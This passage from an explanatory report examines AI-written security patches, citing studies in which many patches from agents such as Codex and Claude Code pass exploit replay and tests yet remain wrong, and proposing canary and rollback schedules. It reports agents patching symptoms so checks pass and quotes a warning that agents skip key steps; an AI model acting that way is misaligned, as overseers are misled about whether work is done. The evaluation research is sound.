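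Attackers can also adapt to a company's habits. *When Replay Misranks Vulnerability Patching Rules* (2025) analyzes this possibility with game theory. If every company tested patches for exactly three days, attackers would have a strong reason to strike within that time.

In practice, a company rarely knows λ. Suppose a company with slow tests thinks attackers are probably not active yet (λ = 0.0005) but may already be (λ = 0.05). If it puts the chance that they are active above about 4%, it should install the patch at once, because waiting does far more harm in that case. The estimate matters much less when tests are fast. With μ at 48, some testing is worthwhile as long as the average λ is below 0.24, or about a 21% chance of a successful attack each day.

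## How often are AI-written patches wrong?

The calculation in the last section assumed that one patch in 20 does damage. AI-written patches can be wrong much more often than that before anyone reviews them. In three studies, researchers checked patches that had stopped the known exploit and passed the project's own tests, and found that between 26% and 46% of them were wrong. Most of the vulnerabilities were memory errors in C and C++ programs, and one study deliberately chose hard ones, so the range doesn't apply to all AI-written patches.

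### How a patching agent works

A patching agent starts with the source code, a working exploit and usually a crash report, which lists the functions that were running when the program failed. It then works in a loop:

1. It reads the code around the crash and looks for the cause.
2. It edits the code.
3. It compiles the program.
4. It replays the exploit, which should now fail.
5. It runs the project's existing tests.
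6. If any step fails, it reads the error message and tries again.

The agent stops at the first patch that passes, or when it runs out of time or money. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, found this loop in all seven finalists in a US government contest for automated patching, although one skipped the existing tests.

Retrying helps the agent recover from mistakes, but it also gives wrong patches more chances to pass. If the agent has misunderstood the flaw and each wrong patch has a 10% chance of passing the checks by luck, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts passes is about 65%.

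*SoK* (Khurana and Jain, 2025) ranks checks on a fix in five levels. The first is to confirm that the program still runs, and the second is to replay the original exploit. The third adds thorough regression tests. The fourth is to look for other vulnerabilities, for example by fuzzing, which means feeding the program large numbers of altered inputs. The fifth is to test variants of the original flaw. The ordinary loop reaches the third level at best, and only if the project's tests are thorough.

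### A wrong patch that passes every check

Suppose an agent has to fix the path traversal flaw in the payment company's web library. The old code looked for `../` before decoding the address, so the exploit `%2e%2e%2fbank.key` got through. The agent adds one condition:

```python
def find_file(address):
    if "../" in address or "%2f" in address.lower():
        raise Forbidden()
    return PUBLIC_FOLDER + decode(address)
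```

The new condition rejects any address with an encoded slash. The project has two tests, one for an ordinary file and one for a plain `../`.

| Request | What should happen | What the patched library does |
|---|---|---|
| `logo.png` (existing test) | Accept | Accepts |
| `../bank.key` (existing test) | Reject | Rejects |
| `%2e%2e%2fbank.key` (the exploit) | Reject | Rejects |
| `%2e%2e/bank.key` | Reject | Hands over the bank credentials |
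| `INV%2F2231` | Accept | Rejects |

The code compiles, the exploit fails and both tests pass, so the agent stops. But an attacker who encodes the dots but not the slash can still steal the credentials, and the shop with slashes in its invoice numbers can't take payments. A better patch would decode the address, work out which file it points to and check whether that file is in the public folder. It would also need a rule for slashes that are part of an invoice number.

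### The AI Cyber Challenge

Zhang and colleagues studied the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a contest that DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025. In the final, seven systems worked for about 143 hours without human help on open-source programs that contained 63 flaws, most of which the organizers had planted.

In August 2025, DARPA announced that the teams in its AIxCC final had found 86% of the planted flaws and patched 68%, up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. Its announcement describes the 68% as a share of the flaws found, but the counts don't fit that. According to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*, the teams found 54 of the 63 flaws and patched 43, which is 68% of all the flaws and 80% of those found. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* uses a total of 70 flaws, so the shares would be 77% found and 61%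 patched. A patch took 45 minutes on average.

These percentages combine the work of all seven teams, so no single system did this well. They also leave out the wrong patches that teams submitted. *PatchIsland* (2026) explains that the organizers checked patches by hand after the contest, so a patch that stopped the exploit and passed the tests could still be judged wrong. Zhang and colleagues report that about 16% of the patches from the winner, Team Atlanta, and about 21% of those from the runner-up, Trail of Bits, were wrong.

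Two other teams did far worse, with only 32% and 23% of their patches accepted, mostly because their systems submitted bursts of bad patches for one or two programs. A team that was right half the time on a program lost only 6% of its points there, but a hospital that installed those patches would suffer much greater harm.

A fifth team, Shellphish, had no patches rejected. Its system fuzzed each patched program for five minutes before submitting the patch, which probably helped. Zhang and colleagues think strict filtering and the particular flaws the system patched also explain the result.

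The researchers then gave the same flaws to two simpler agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and a minimal agent called MultiRetrieval. Claude Code produced patches for 53 flaws that passed every automatic check, but two experts judged 20 of those patches wrong. MultiRetrieval produced passing patches for 57 flaws, and the experts judged 26 wrong. Some of the wrong patches stopped the crash without fixing its cause, for instance by limiting how many times an endless loop could run. Others changed what the program did. One gave an image the wrong colors along its edges, and another rewrote links inside an archive when it should only have checked where they pointed.

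Textbook flaws were easier. The simple agents could fix some path traversal flaws correctly by decoding an address before checking it.

Claude Code's attempts cost about $120 in model fees, much less than the full person-week of expert time needed to review the patches. Compiling can also use up a short deadline. Team Atlanta's system allowed 30 minutes per flaw, and one of its agents spent so much of that time building the network analyzer Wireshark that it couldn't finish a patch it was otherwise able to write.

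### PatchBench

*PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the most demanding test so far. The researchers doubted an older benchmark, SEC-bench, on which OpenAI's coding agent Codex solved 97.3% of 300 tasks. SEC-bench uses public flaws with public fixes, and it only checks whether the original exploit still works. When the researchers compared three agents' patches with the developers' own, about a quarter were nearly identical. The models may have remembered those fixes from their training data.

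The agents also tended to edit code named in the crash report. In 92 of the SEC-bench tasks, the developers had fixed code that the report didn't mention. In 64% of those cases, Codex edited a function named in the report, and its patch still stopped the exploit.

PatchBench has 213 tasks from 32 C and C++ projects, covering 16 types of flaw. In every task, the correct fix lies outside the functions in the crash report. Shen and colleagues wrote or cleaned up a reference patch for each task by hand. To make memorized fixes useless, they also moved each old flaw into a newer version of its program and rewrote the code around it. The share of near-copies then fell to between 0% and 1.4%.

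A patch has to meet two conditions:

- **Security:** The researchers fuzz the vulnerable program for 20 minutes to produce variants of the exploit. None of them may crash the patched program.
- **Semantics:** On ordinary inputs, the patched program must not produce new memory errors, and its output must match that of the program with the reference patch. It must also pass every project test that the reference version passes.

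Shen and colleagues tested 11 agents, most with a limit of $5 per task. The table shows seven of them and the average for all 11.

| Agent and model | Stops the original exploit | Meets the security condition | Meets the semantic condition | Meets both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 70.0% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% |
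| Atlantis (Team Atlanta's AIxCC system) | 92.0% | 70.9% | 66.7% | 48.4% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 64.8% | 44.1% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 56.8% | 42.3% |
| RoboDuck (another AIxCC system) | 46.5% | 39.9% | 51.6% | 29.6% |
| Average of all 11 | 83.1% | 65.9% | 63.4% | 45.3% |

On average, 38% of the tasks ended with a patch that stopped the exploit but failed a stricter check. There were 67 tasks that no agent solved. Tripling Codex's spending limit to $15 raised its score by only about two points. A better model helped more. With the open-source agent OpenHands, replacing GPT-5 with GPT-5.6 Sol raised the share of fully correct patches by 16 points but the share that stopped the exploit by only two, so testing only the exploit would have missed most of the improvement.

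The gap overstates how many wrong patches an agent would miss in real use, because the agents were told to compile the program and replay the exploit but not to run the project's tests. The percentages imply that Codex's patches stopped the exploit in 207 tasks and that 81 of those patches failed a stricter check. At most 22 of the 81 could have failed the project's tests. So even if Codex had run those tests and discarded every patch that failed, between 32% and 39% of the remaining patches would have been wrong.

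About half of Codex's 81 bad patches added a narrow check near the crash, and other versions of the exploit could bypass that check. Other patches removed too much code. In nDPI, a program that identifies network traffic, Trail of Bits' AIxCC system stopped an overflow by deleting the whole block of code that extracted details of encrypted connections.

If the researchers had not compared outputs, the average score would have been 8.1 points higher. For Codex, the comparison caught 18 patches that had passed every other check, and when the researchers reviewed them by hand, all 18 were wrong.

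PatchBench still misses some errors. The researchers found that 7.1% of the Codex patches that passed all its checks left part of the cause unfixed, which would lower Codex's true score to about 55%. But the benchmark leaves out the easier flaws whose cause is visible in the crash report, so an agent working through a normal backlog should do better than these scores suggest.

### Fixing the cause or only the crash

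*Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Wang, Basque and colleagues, 2026) used an ordinary mix of 178 C and C++ flaws and had people make the final judgment. Its agent, Kumushi, is built to find the cause of a flaw before editing the code. Kumushi fuzzes the program for up to 12 hours to find other inputs that crash it, records which functions run each time, and gives the AI model the 20 most suspicious functions.

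The researchers compared Kumushi with Codex, using GPT-5.2 in both. For almost every flaw, each agent produced a patch that passed the exploit replay and the project's tests. Twelve hours of fuzzing then found failures in 23 of Kumushi's 175 patches and 21 of Codex's 174, leaving 152 and 153. By these automatic measures, the two agents did about equally well.

Security researchers who didn't know which agent had written each patch judged that 15% of Kumushi's surviving patches and 22% of Codex's treated only the symptom. That gap could be due to chance. The evidence of a difference is stronger for the 144 flaws where both agents had a surviving patch, because the reviewers could compare the two directly. They preferred Kumushi's patch for 68 flaws and Codex's for 39, and rated the rest equal.

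Kumushi cost an average of $4.02 per flaw, compared with $0.86 for Codex. It also made unrelated edits in 28% of its patches, compared with 22% for Codex, and a maintainer has to review those edits too. Kumushi's instructions included advice on writing good fixes, which Codex didn't get, so the search for causes may not explain the whole difference.

Kumushi checks its patches by replaying only the original exploit, even though it has already spent hours collecting others. Replaying those as well would take little extra effort and would probably have caught some of the 23 patches that later failed.

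Across the three studies, the results for patches that had passed the ordinary checks look like this:

| Study | Agent | Passed exploit replay and existing tests | Later found wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | MultiRetrieval | 57 | 26 (46%) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Claude Code | 53 | 20 (38%) |
| Shen and colleagues | Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 185–207 | 59–81 (32–39%) |
| Wang and colleagues | Codex, GPT-5.2 | 174 | 55 (32%) |
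| Wang and colleagues | Kumushi, GPT-5.2 | 175 | 46 (26%) |

"Wrong" means slightly different things in different rows of the table. Wang and colleagues count a patch as wrong if it treats only the symptom, even if it survives 12 hours of fuzzing and might never cause trouble. They also didn't ask their reviewers to run the program on ordinary inputs and compare outputs, so the reviewers may have missed changes in behavior that PatchBench would catch. The table also can't show whether newer models are better, because the flaws differ from study to study.

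### Comparing the old program with the new one

PatchBench can compare outputs because it includes a correct patch for every task. A company with a new flaw has no such patch, but it can compare the patched program with the old one, which is unsafe but mostly does what its users expect on ordinary inputs. Running both versions on the same inputs and looking for differences is called differential testing.

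*DEEPDIFF* (Sarker and Lahiri, 2026) presents a tool that does this for security patches. It adds code to the affected function to record the values it writes, then runs the original and patched versions on inputs that don't trigger the flaw and reports any difference. In one example, a wrong patch to OpenSC, a program for smart cards, reversed a condition and so rejected every valid file name. The patch compiled, stopped the crash and passed the project's tests. But the original program created a file when given a valid name and the patched one refused, so a single ordinary input was enough to expose the problem.

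Finding inputs that reach the changed code is the hard part. DeepDiff has an AI model read both versions of the code, suggest where they might behave differently and turn each suggestion into an input.

Sarker and Lahiri tested the tool on 385 patches that all stopped the original exploit. Of these, 134 were the developers' own patches or equivalent to them. The other 251 were wrong, and the researchers made them by introducing errors into the developers' fixes, such as swapping "and" for "or" or shifting a limit by one.

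| Method | Wrong patches caught | Correct patches flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Compare versions, with inputs made by altering the exploit | 10% | 6% |
| Compare versions, with inputs an AI model wrote from the code and crash report | 46% | 16% |
| Compare versions, with inputs based on the AI model's suggested differences | 64% | 18% |
| Same, but only if the suggestion described a visible change | 62% | 13% |
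| AI model reads both versions and nothing runs | 79% | 19% |

Running the new version on ordinary inputs without comparing it to the old one caught only 6% of the wrong patches. The comparison is therefore essential, but the main method, which includes it, still missed about 90 of the 251 wrong patches.

The AI model caught more wrong patches when it only read the code, possibly because it detected effects outside the one function the tool recorded. But a wrong patch counted as caught even if the model flagged it for the wrong reason. When the researchers ran the usable inputs based on the model's suggestions, only 65% showed a difference.

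Many of the false alarms came from developers who had changed the program's behavior on purpose, so somebody has to decide whether each difference was intended. This kind of review would suit the payment company. If its test inputs included `INV%2F2231`, the tool would show that the old library accepted the number and the new one rejected it, and an engineer who knew the shop would see the problem at once.

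Suppose 30 of every 100 agent-written patches that pass the ordinary checks are wrong. At DeepDiff's rates, it would flag about 19 of the wrong ones and 13 of the right ones. An engineer would have 32 patches to review, and about 16% of the other 68 would still be wrong.

This estimate is probably too optimistic. Sarker and Lahiri used artificial errors in single-function fixes. Real agents often add a narrow check in the wrong place, which may leave ordinary behavior unchanged. If it does, differential testing on ordinary inputs can't catch the bad patch. In the example, `%2e%2e/bank.key` works on both the old and new libraries, so comparing them would show no difference. Catching such a patch requires testing it with variants of the exploit.

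DeepDiff also depends on crashes to tell attacks from ordinary inputs. A path traversal attack doesn't crash anything, since the old library returns the file as if the request were normal. For such flaws, someone has to specify what must never happen, such as serving a file from outside the public folder.

### When the agent also writes the tests

Many projects have few tests for the code around a flaw. The agent can write more, but it may repeat the mistake it made in the patch. In the example, it treated the encoded slash as the danger. Tests based on the same assumption would check that the library rejects `%2e%2e%2f`, `%2E%2E%2F` and perhaps an encoded slash in the middle of an address. They would all pass, but none would try `%2e%2e/`, which is dangerous. The agent might even write a test that requires the library to reject `INV%2F2231`, and that test would fail when a later engineer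 repaired the invoice problem.

More tests written by the agent itself add little, because they can repeat its misunderstanding of the flaw. Suppose an agent misunderstands 10% of flaws, and tests written by someone else would catch 80% of the resulting wrong patches. Then 2% of all patches would be wrong and still pass the tests. If the agent wrote the tests instead, and they shared its misunderstanding half the time but otherwise worked equally well, that figure would be 6%.

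Giving the tests or the review to a second agent may not solve this if both agents run on the same model. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave 150 Python tasks to seven agent systems, some with a single agent and others with separate planners, programmers and reviewers. They looked for "silent failures", insecure code that runs and passes the available tests. After an automatic scan and a manual review, they confirmed 170 in 1,030 runs.

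In 82 of these, the agent left out a necessary protection. In one task, it had to stop attackers from injecting commands into a program. It added a length check and renamed some variables, but kept the dangerous call. In another 36, the protection was too weak. One agent tried to prevent path traversal by comparing text instead of working out the actual path, much like the patch in the example. In the remaining 52, the agent introduced a new weakness, such as a password written into the code.

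The systems often made the same mistakes. Of the 170 failures, 107 came from 26 tasks on which at least three of the seven systems left the same type of weakness. This may reflect a blind spot in GPT-4o-mini, the model all seven used, or the task descriptions and insecure starting code they shared. The study can't separate these causes, and researchers would have to repeat the tasks with different models to do so.

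Bai and colleagues also report that AI reviewers rarely noticed the problem in these cases. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the 170 cases include only failures that remained at the end, not weaknesses that a reviewer spotted and had fixed.

The 170 failures don't imply a 17% error rate for today's agents either. GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, and more than half of the tasks involved writing secure code rather than repairing a known flaw. The researchers also chose later tasks to find more kinds of failure, and the scan could have missed some failures.

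Tests are safest when they don't depend on the agent's own understanding of the flaw. The unpatched program can show the expected behavior on ordinary inputs, and a fuzzer can generate variants of the exploit. Replaying the payment company's past requests on a copy of the service would test invoice numbers that an agent would be unlikely to think of.

### Do people make fewer mistakes?

These studies can't show whether AI-written patches are wrong more often than human-written ones. Li and Paxson found that about 7% of security fixes were incomplete and nearly 5% were damaging, which looks much better than anything in the tables above. But they counted fixes that open-source projects had already accepted, while the AI studies tested patches that no maintainer had seen. Li and Paxson also didn't fuzz every fix for hours or compare its output with a reference.

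Researchers find more faults in developers' fixes when they examine them closely. Shen and colleagues discarded some tasks while building PatchBench because the official fix didn't address the cause. One such fix, in the graphics library Skia, only changed how the program read the test input, so that the exploit no longer worked. For the same reason, Wang and colleagues didn't treat developers' fixes as correct answers. Neither group reports an error rate for developers' fixes.

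A fair comparison would put the developer's first fix and the agent's patch for the same flaw through the same fuzzing, output comparison and expert review, without telling the reviewers who wrote which. The researchers already have most of what they would need to do this.

Until then, a company should at least find out whether a person has reviewed a patch. Suppose 20% of unreviewed AI-written patches would break something, instead of the 5% assumed earlier. For a quiet flaw and slow tests, the best delay would rise from 3.2 to 6.0 days. During active attacks, a company with fast tests should run them for 89 minutes instead of 47. A company with slow tests should still install the patch at once.

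### Getting patches accepted

Outside these experiments, a patch usually needs a maintainer's approval. After the AI Cyber Challenge, DARPA offered the finalists $1.4 million in bonuses for finding and fixing flaws in important real software, and tracked how they dealt with the maintainers. By the time the program ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 flaws, Cybersecurity Dive reports. During the contest, the systems had been less successful at patching real flaws than planted ones. Zhang and colleagues count 25 real flaws discovered and 12 patched.

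The gap is much larger on Anthropic's public dashboard, where only about 6% of the flaws reported by late May 2026 had a known patch. This figure doesn't measure how often AI-written patches are accepted, because many of the reports were recent, a maintainer may have written the fix, and some projects may have fixed a flaw without telling Anthropic.

Patching agents could shorten the queue of unpatched flaws if maintainers could trust the agents' patches. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that an expert takes 16 minutes to review one patch. At that rate, reviewing one patch for each of the roughly 1,500 flaws without a known patch would take about 400 hours, or ten working weeks for one person. If 30% of the patches were wrong, about 450 would need another attempt and another review.

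## What verification cadence should a patching agent follow?

A patching agent could write, test and install patches faster than any team of people, but in recent studies about a third of the AI-written patches that passed the ordinary checks were wrong. Whoever runs the agent has to decide which checks each patch must pass, how long those checks should run and when a person steps in. People disagree most about the person's role.

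### Who decides that a patch goes in?

Some want a person to approve every patch. Goldstein warns that an agent "will skip the step that mattered" to deliver the answer its user asked for, and wants someone who understands the system to sign off on whatever goes into production. In *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, Bressers (2026) interviews Hoodlet, who co-wrote a study for the password manager company 1Password on AI-written patches. Underhill (2026) reports in *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time* that the patches failed to fully fix the flaw in more than half of the cases. 1Password concluded that people still need to review them.

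The main objection is that there are too few reviewers. A tired reviewer may also approve everything, much as the boards at British financial firms approved over 90% of major changes. When the patch is a Windows update with hundreds of fixes and no source code, a reviewer has little to examine.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) prefers automatic installation and tells organizations to "update by default". Qualys (2024) lists the NCSC's targets as 5 days for internet-facing software, 7 for operating systems and applications, and 14 for internal systems. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2022) gives an example configuration that offers Windows updates on the day of release and stops users from pausing them. This suits a small business with no test environment, which would otherwise probably install the same patch untested a few weeks later. The security newsletter Resilient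 Cyber raises the common objection that automatic updates can disrupt systems and make thorough testing harder. But the NCSC doesn't mean that every machine should update at once, and Nucleus Security's *National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) Vulnerability Management Guidance 2.0 Checklist* includes testing and staged rollouts.

Dick O'Brien of Symantec wants teams to mitigate first. The NCSC moved partly in this direction on December 1, 2026, when it advised organizations to reduce what they expose to the internet and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. But a mitigation leaves the flaw in place and can itself cause an outage. In myITforum's *Patching under AI pressure* (2026), Rod Trent recommends isolating machines or blocking vulnerable programs when a patch can't go out in time, but warns that this only buys time.

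Another approach is to give an agent more freedom as its record improves. Microsoft does something similar with Secure Boot certificates, which Windows computers use to check their startup software. A computer gets new certificates only after "demonstrating sufficient successful update signals", according to Microsoft's *The May 2026 Windows security update is now available*. But a good record is weak evidence about rare failures. To be 95% confident that an agent breaks something with fewer than 1% of patches, its owner would need to see 299 patches in a row without a breakage. A new AI model or an unfamiliar product would make much of that record irrelevant.

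One sensible way to combine these approaches is to let the agent install a software maker's patches automatically once they pass its checks, but have a person review any code the agent wrote itself. Mitigations can help protect systems in the meantime. A good record can justify shorter waits between steps, but it shouldn't remove a step, because CrowdStrike trusted the file that crashed millions of computers partly because of its earlier successes.

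### Saving time without dropping checks

Amazon's finished code once took an average of 16 days to reach customers, according to AWS's *Going faster with continuous delivery*. Building and installing the code took less than an hour, but almost 14 days were spent waiting for people to start builds, tests and installations. An agent can start each step as soon as the previous one ends, so it can avoid most of that wait without testing less.

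The agent can also run only the tests that a change could affect. A tool records which functions each test uses, and when a patch changes a function, the agent runs the tests that use it. Microsoft now has AI pick the regression tests that a Windows fix is most likely to affect, according to its *Evolving Windows vulnerability management to meet the speed of AI-powered discovery* (2026). If the payment company has 2,000 tests that take four hours in total, and 40 of them use the refund report, a patch to that report needs about five minutes of testing. But every payment goes through the web library, so the agent would have to run nearly all 2,000 tests for a patch to the library.

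Test selection can also miss indirect effects, such as a changed default setting that another program relies on. The agent should run the remaining tests during the canary stage and finish them before the patch reaches more machines.

Parallel test environments help when the tests can't be narrowed down. Splitting the four-hour suite across eight copies of the payment service could cut it to about 30 minutes, plus setup time. Adding more copies stops helping once the longest single test takes up most of the run time. AWS also runs separate pipelines for application code, operating system patches and configuration, so a failed test in one doesn't hold up the others.

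Engineers can test a patch on real traffic without exposing customers to it. George Lewis, of Amazon's storage service S3, describes this "shadow mode" in a talk transcribed by Kazuya in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. The system copies customers' requests to the new version and compares its responses with those of the old one, but customers receive only the old version's responses. Lewis uses it for upgrades that should leave behavior unchanged, as most security patches should. To avoid charging every shopper twice, the payment company would have to connect the new version to a simulated bank.

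Lewis also argues that anything customers already do "is part of your specification even if it's not written down". By that standard, `INV%2F2231` belongs in the payment company's tests.

Restarts also delay patching because users and hospitals put them off. In May 2026, Microsoft turned on "hotpatching" by default for compatible devices that Autopatch manages, so most of their security updates take effect without a restart. Microsoft reports that four companies with 30,000 to 70,000 devices each patched 90% of them in half the time.

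Automatic rollback limits the damage if these checks all miss a fault. AWS's system monitors error rates, response times and other signs of trouble, and reinstalls the previous version if they cross a threshold. The rollback often starts before the on-call engineer responds. Microsoft can undo one faulty change in a Windows update and leave the rest in place, which avoids reopening hundreds of other flaws. But if the faulty change is itself a security fix, undoing it reopens the flaw it fixed.

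### What do Google, Amazon and Microsoft do?

Google's *Canarying Releases* recommends comparing the canary with machines running the old version at the same time. Comparing the same machines before and after the change is riskier, because traffic may also have changed. The canary should be large enough and run long enough to handle a representative mix of requests, including at busy times, since many performance faults appear only under heavy load. Google also strongly advises running only one canary at a time. With two, it is harder to tell which change caused a fault, so a company with 60 patches a week would need to bundle some or keep its canaries short.

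Google suggests tracking at most perhaps a dozen metrics, chosen for how well they reflect problems that users would notice. One reason to limit the number is false alarms. If each of 12 metrics has an independent 1% chance of raising a false alarm, about 11% of harmless patches will trigger at least one, and operators may start to ignore the alarms.

AWS installs a change on a single machine or a similarly small unit, waits at least an hour, and then updates the rest of one quiet region in steps. It waits at least 12 hours after that region and two to four hours after each later group of regions. The whole process takes four or five business days. AWS can also require a minimum amount of traffic, such as 100 requests of a certain type, before moving on.

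For an urgent security fix, AWS shortens the waits but keeps every step. Its most senior engineers review the change, the team includes only what the fix needs, and people watch the installation as it happens. These figures come from a description written when AWS had 24 regions. By late 2025, S3 ran in 39 regions and had cut the final stages of its rollout from six or seven to two after improving its earlier tests. It still updates only one group of data centers in a region at a time.

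Microsoft has sped up its advice to customers. In April 2026, AriaUpdated (2026), in *Protect your estate*, announced that a Windows device now counts as "current" if it installs a security update within three days. It is "exposed" from three to seven days, and "critical" after that. Many organizations had previously aimed for 14 or 28 days. Trent gives Microsoft's example of how to divide devices into groups, which it calls rings:

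| Ring | Days before the update is offered | Days until installation is forced | Grace period before a forced restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ring 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Last | 2 | 1 | 2 |

A device in the last ring that took all the time it was allowed would finish on day five, when Microsoft would already count it as exposed. AWS's normal rollout of its own software would also be too slow by this measure. The example starts each ring only a day after the previous one, so a fault that takes two days to appear could reach every ring.

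A government can require both fast patching and testing. New Zealand's electronic intelligence agency, GCSB, requires other agencies to install critical patches on classified systems within two days and to have a process for evaluating or testing patches. CISA's directive has no such testing requirement.

There is little public evidence on how many outages canaries prevent. Engineers at the navigation app Waze estimated that canaries could prevent a quarter of its incidents, according to Davidovich and Chamley's *Canary analysis*. The estimate is old and comes from one company, but if it is even roughly right, the reduction is worthwhile.

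### How many canaries are enough?

If a fault affects a share p of machines and the company picks n canaries at random, the chance that none of them is affected is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a fault that affects 1% of machines, 299 canaries bring that chance just below 5%. As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance of including at least one affected machine takes about 3/p canaries.

| Share of machines affected | Canaries needed for a 95% chance of including one |
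|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A small first stage therefore reliably catches only widespread faults. In a company with 1,000 machines, a 1% canary covers 10 machines and has a 95% chance of catching a fault that affects at least 26% of the company's machines. A 10% stage has the same chance of catching a fault that affects about 3% of machines, and a 50% stage has the same chance for one that affects 0.5%.

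The formula assumes that the company picks canaries at random. If all the canaries are new laptops in the IT department, the company could have 299 of them and still miss a fault that affects only old cash registers. The canary group should include every important type of machine, even the rare ones.

The payment company's ten servers are identical, so the number of servers matters less than the variety of payments they handle. If one payment in 500 has a slash in its invoice number, a canary must handle 1,497 payments to have a 95% chance of getting at least one. At 3,000 payments an hour, that would take about 50 hours for a canary that gets 1% of the traffic and about five hours for one that gets 10%. Replaying last month's requests on a copy of the service would be much faster.

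The agent also has to detect the failure in the canary's results. Suppose 1% of payments normally fail, for reasons such as expired cards. Over 16 hours, a 10% canary would handle 4,800 payments, of which about 48 would normally fail. The slash fault would add about ten failures, an increase that could easily be due to chance. But if the agent counts failures separately for each shop, it will find that one shop's payments are all failing.

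### Why can't more machines replace time?

Adding canaries helps catch faults that occur at random, such as the occasional restarts after Intel's Spectre fix, but not faults that occur only on particular dates. If a patch breaks a job that prepares the monthly accounts on the 1st, 10,000 canaries running from the 10th to the 13th will all look healthy, because p, the chance of a canary hitting the fault, is zero on those days.

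The company can test a monthly job without waiting for the first of the month by running it on a copy of the system, either with last month's data or with the copy's clock set forward. The agent needs a list of scheduled jobs to do this, including quarterly and yearly ones.

Slow faults can also leave early signs. If a patch makes a server leak 40 MB of memory an hour, the server may take 400 hours to use up 16 GB and crash. After eight hours it has already leaked 320 MB, which the agent could detect by comparing its memory use with that of an unpatched server. A canary that only checks whether the server is running would miss the leak.

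Some faults appear only when several conditions coincide. Even a two-week canary would probably have missed the defect behind Microsoft's email outage, for example. To handle such faults, a company needs realistic load tests and a rollback that still works months later.

### A proposed schedule for a three-day deadline

The proposed schedule below builds on these practices, but nobody has tested it as a whole. It assumes that the company has automated tests, can roll back patches and has someone on call.

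| Hours | What the agent does | When it stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Saves evidence of any break-in. Tries the mitigation on one server, then applies it everywhere | The exploit still works, or the mitigation blocks ordinary requests |
| 2–8 | Checks that the patch is genuine. Replays the exploit and variants of it, runs the regression tests, compares the old and new versions on past requests and practices the rollback | Any attack works, a test that passed before now fails, a difference has no explanation, or the rollback fails |
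| 8–16 | Installs the patch on 1% of machines | A machine crashes or doesn't restart, or errors exceed a limit set in advance |
| 16–32 | Extends it to 10% | Errors are clearly higher than on unpatched machines, or all requests from one customer fail |
| 32–48 | Extends it to 50% | The same, or too few machines remain in service to handle peak traffic |
| 48–66 | Extends it to all machines | The same |
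| 66–72 | Confirms that every machine is running the patch. Uses the remaining time for repairs | Any machine is still vulnerable; isolate it |

If the agent wrote the patch, a person should review the code between hours 2 and 8. Someone other than the agent should also write at least some of the tests, because the agent may repeat its own misunderstanding in the tests it writes. If the patch came from a vendor and there is no public exploit to replay, the agent should record that nobody has independently checked the security fix, and rely more on the vendor's own tests.

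By hour 32, some machines will have run the patch for a full day and night, including through any nightly jobs. The payment company has only ten servers, so it can't patch 1% of them, but it can patch one and send it 1% of the traffic.

The agent needs exact limits before the rollout starts, or it could explain away a bad result later. In the first stage, the payment company's canary handles about 240 payments in eight hours. If 1% normally fail, the agent could stop the rollout at seven failures. A harmless patch would reach that limit about 1% of the time, while a patch that raised the failure rate to 5% would reach it about 96% of the time. Some companies combine several measurements into one score instead. Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary* suggests starting with thresholds of 95 for a pass and 75 for a marginal result, then adjusting both with experience.

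When the agent stops a rollout, it should roll back the patched machines, keep the mitigation on and call a person. It may prepare a corrected patch, but that patch has to start again at hour 2, because even a small correction can introduce a new fault. The reserve time at the end isn't long enough for a second full rollout, so if the first one fails late, the company will probably miss the deadline unless it can isolate the machines or the rule allows mitigation in place of a patch.

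### What changes with a 12-hour or 14-day deadline?

| Step | 12-hour deadline | 14-day deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Mitigation | Hours 0–1 | Day 0, if it carries little risk |
| Exploit replay and tests | Hours 1–3 | Days 0–4, including the partner-bank trial |
| 1% of machines | Hours 3–4 | Days 4–5 |
| 10% | Hours 4–6 | Days 5–7 |
| 50% | Hours 6–8 | Days 7–9 |
| All machines | Hours 8–10 | Days 9–11 |
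| Reserve | Hours 10–12 | Days 11–14 |

The 12-hour version keeps every step but gives faults much less time to appear. It depends on parallel test environments and a mitigation prepared in advance. The agent should run the selected tests first and finish the full suite before the patch reaches half the machines. It should keep comparing results for at least a week after installation and keep the rollback ready for longer. If the 12 hours fall entirely at night, the agent can replay daytime traffic, but light overnight traffic is a poor test of how the patch handles heavy load.

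With 14 days, the company can run the four-day trial with its partner bank and watch the canaries through a weekend. But some of CISA's 14-day deadlines cover flaws that attackers are already using, and the three-day schedule is safer for those. If attacks begin during the 14-day schedule, the agent should switch to shorter waits but keep the results of the tests it has finished.

### Equipment that can't be rolled back

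A hospital may have no way to reinstall the old software on an infusion pump, and a factory may need days to recalibrate a controller after an update. On such equipment, stopping the rollout protects the remaining machines, but the canary may stay out of service. The canary should therefore be a spare or a machine the organization can do without.

S3's storage servers pose a similar problem because they hold customers' data. Its engineers plan as if every update will fail and lose the server's data, so before updating a server they make sure enough copies exist elsewhere to rebuild it. A hospital could follow the same rule by having replacement pumps ready before it updates any in use.

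Most of the protection for this equipment comes from mitigation. The hospital can put the pumps on a separate network that accepts connections only from the systems they need, and test that network with a spare pump. The agent can prepare the patch and run it on the spare. After that, the manufacturer should confirm that the update is approved for that model, and a person should install it on the pumps one at a time, each while no patient is using it.

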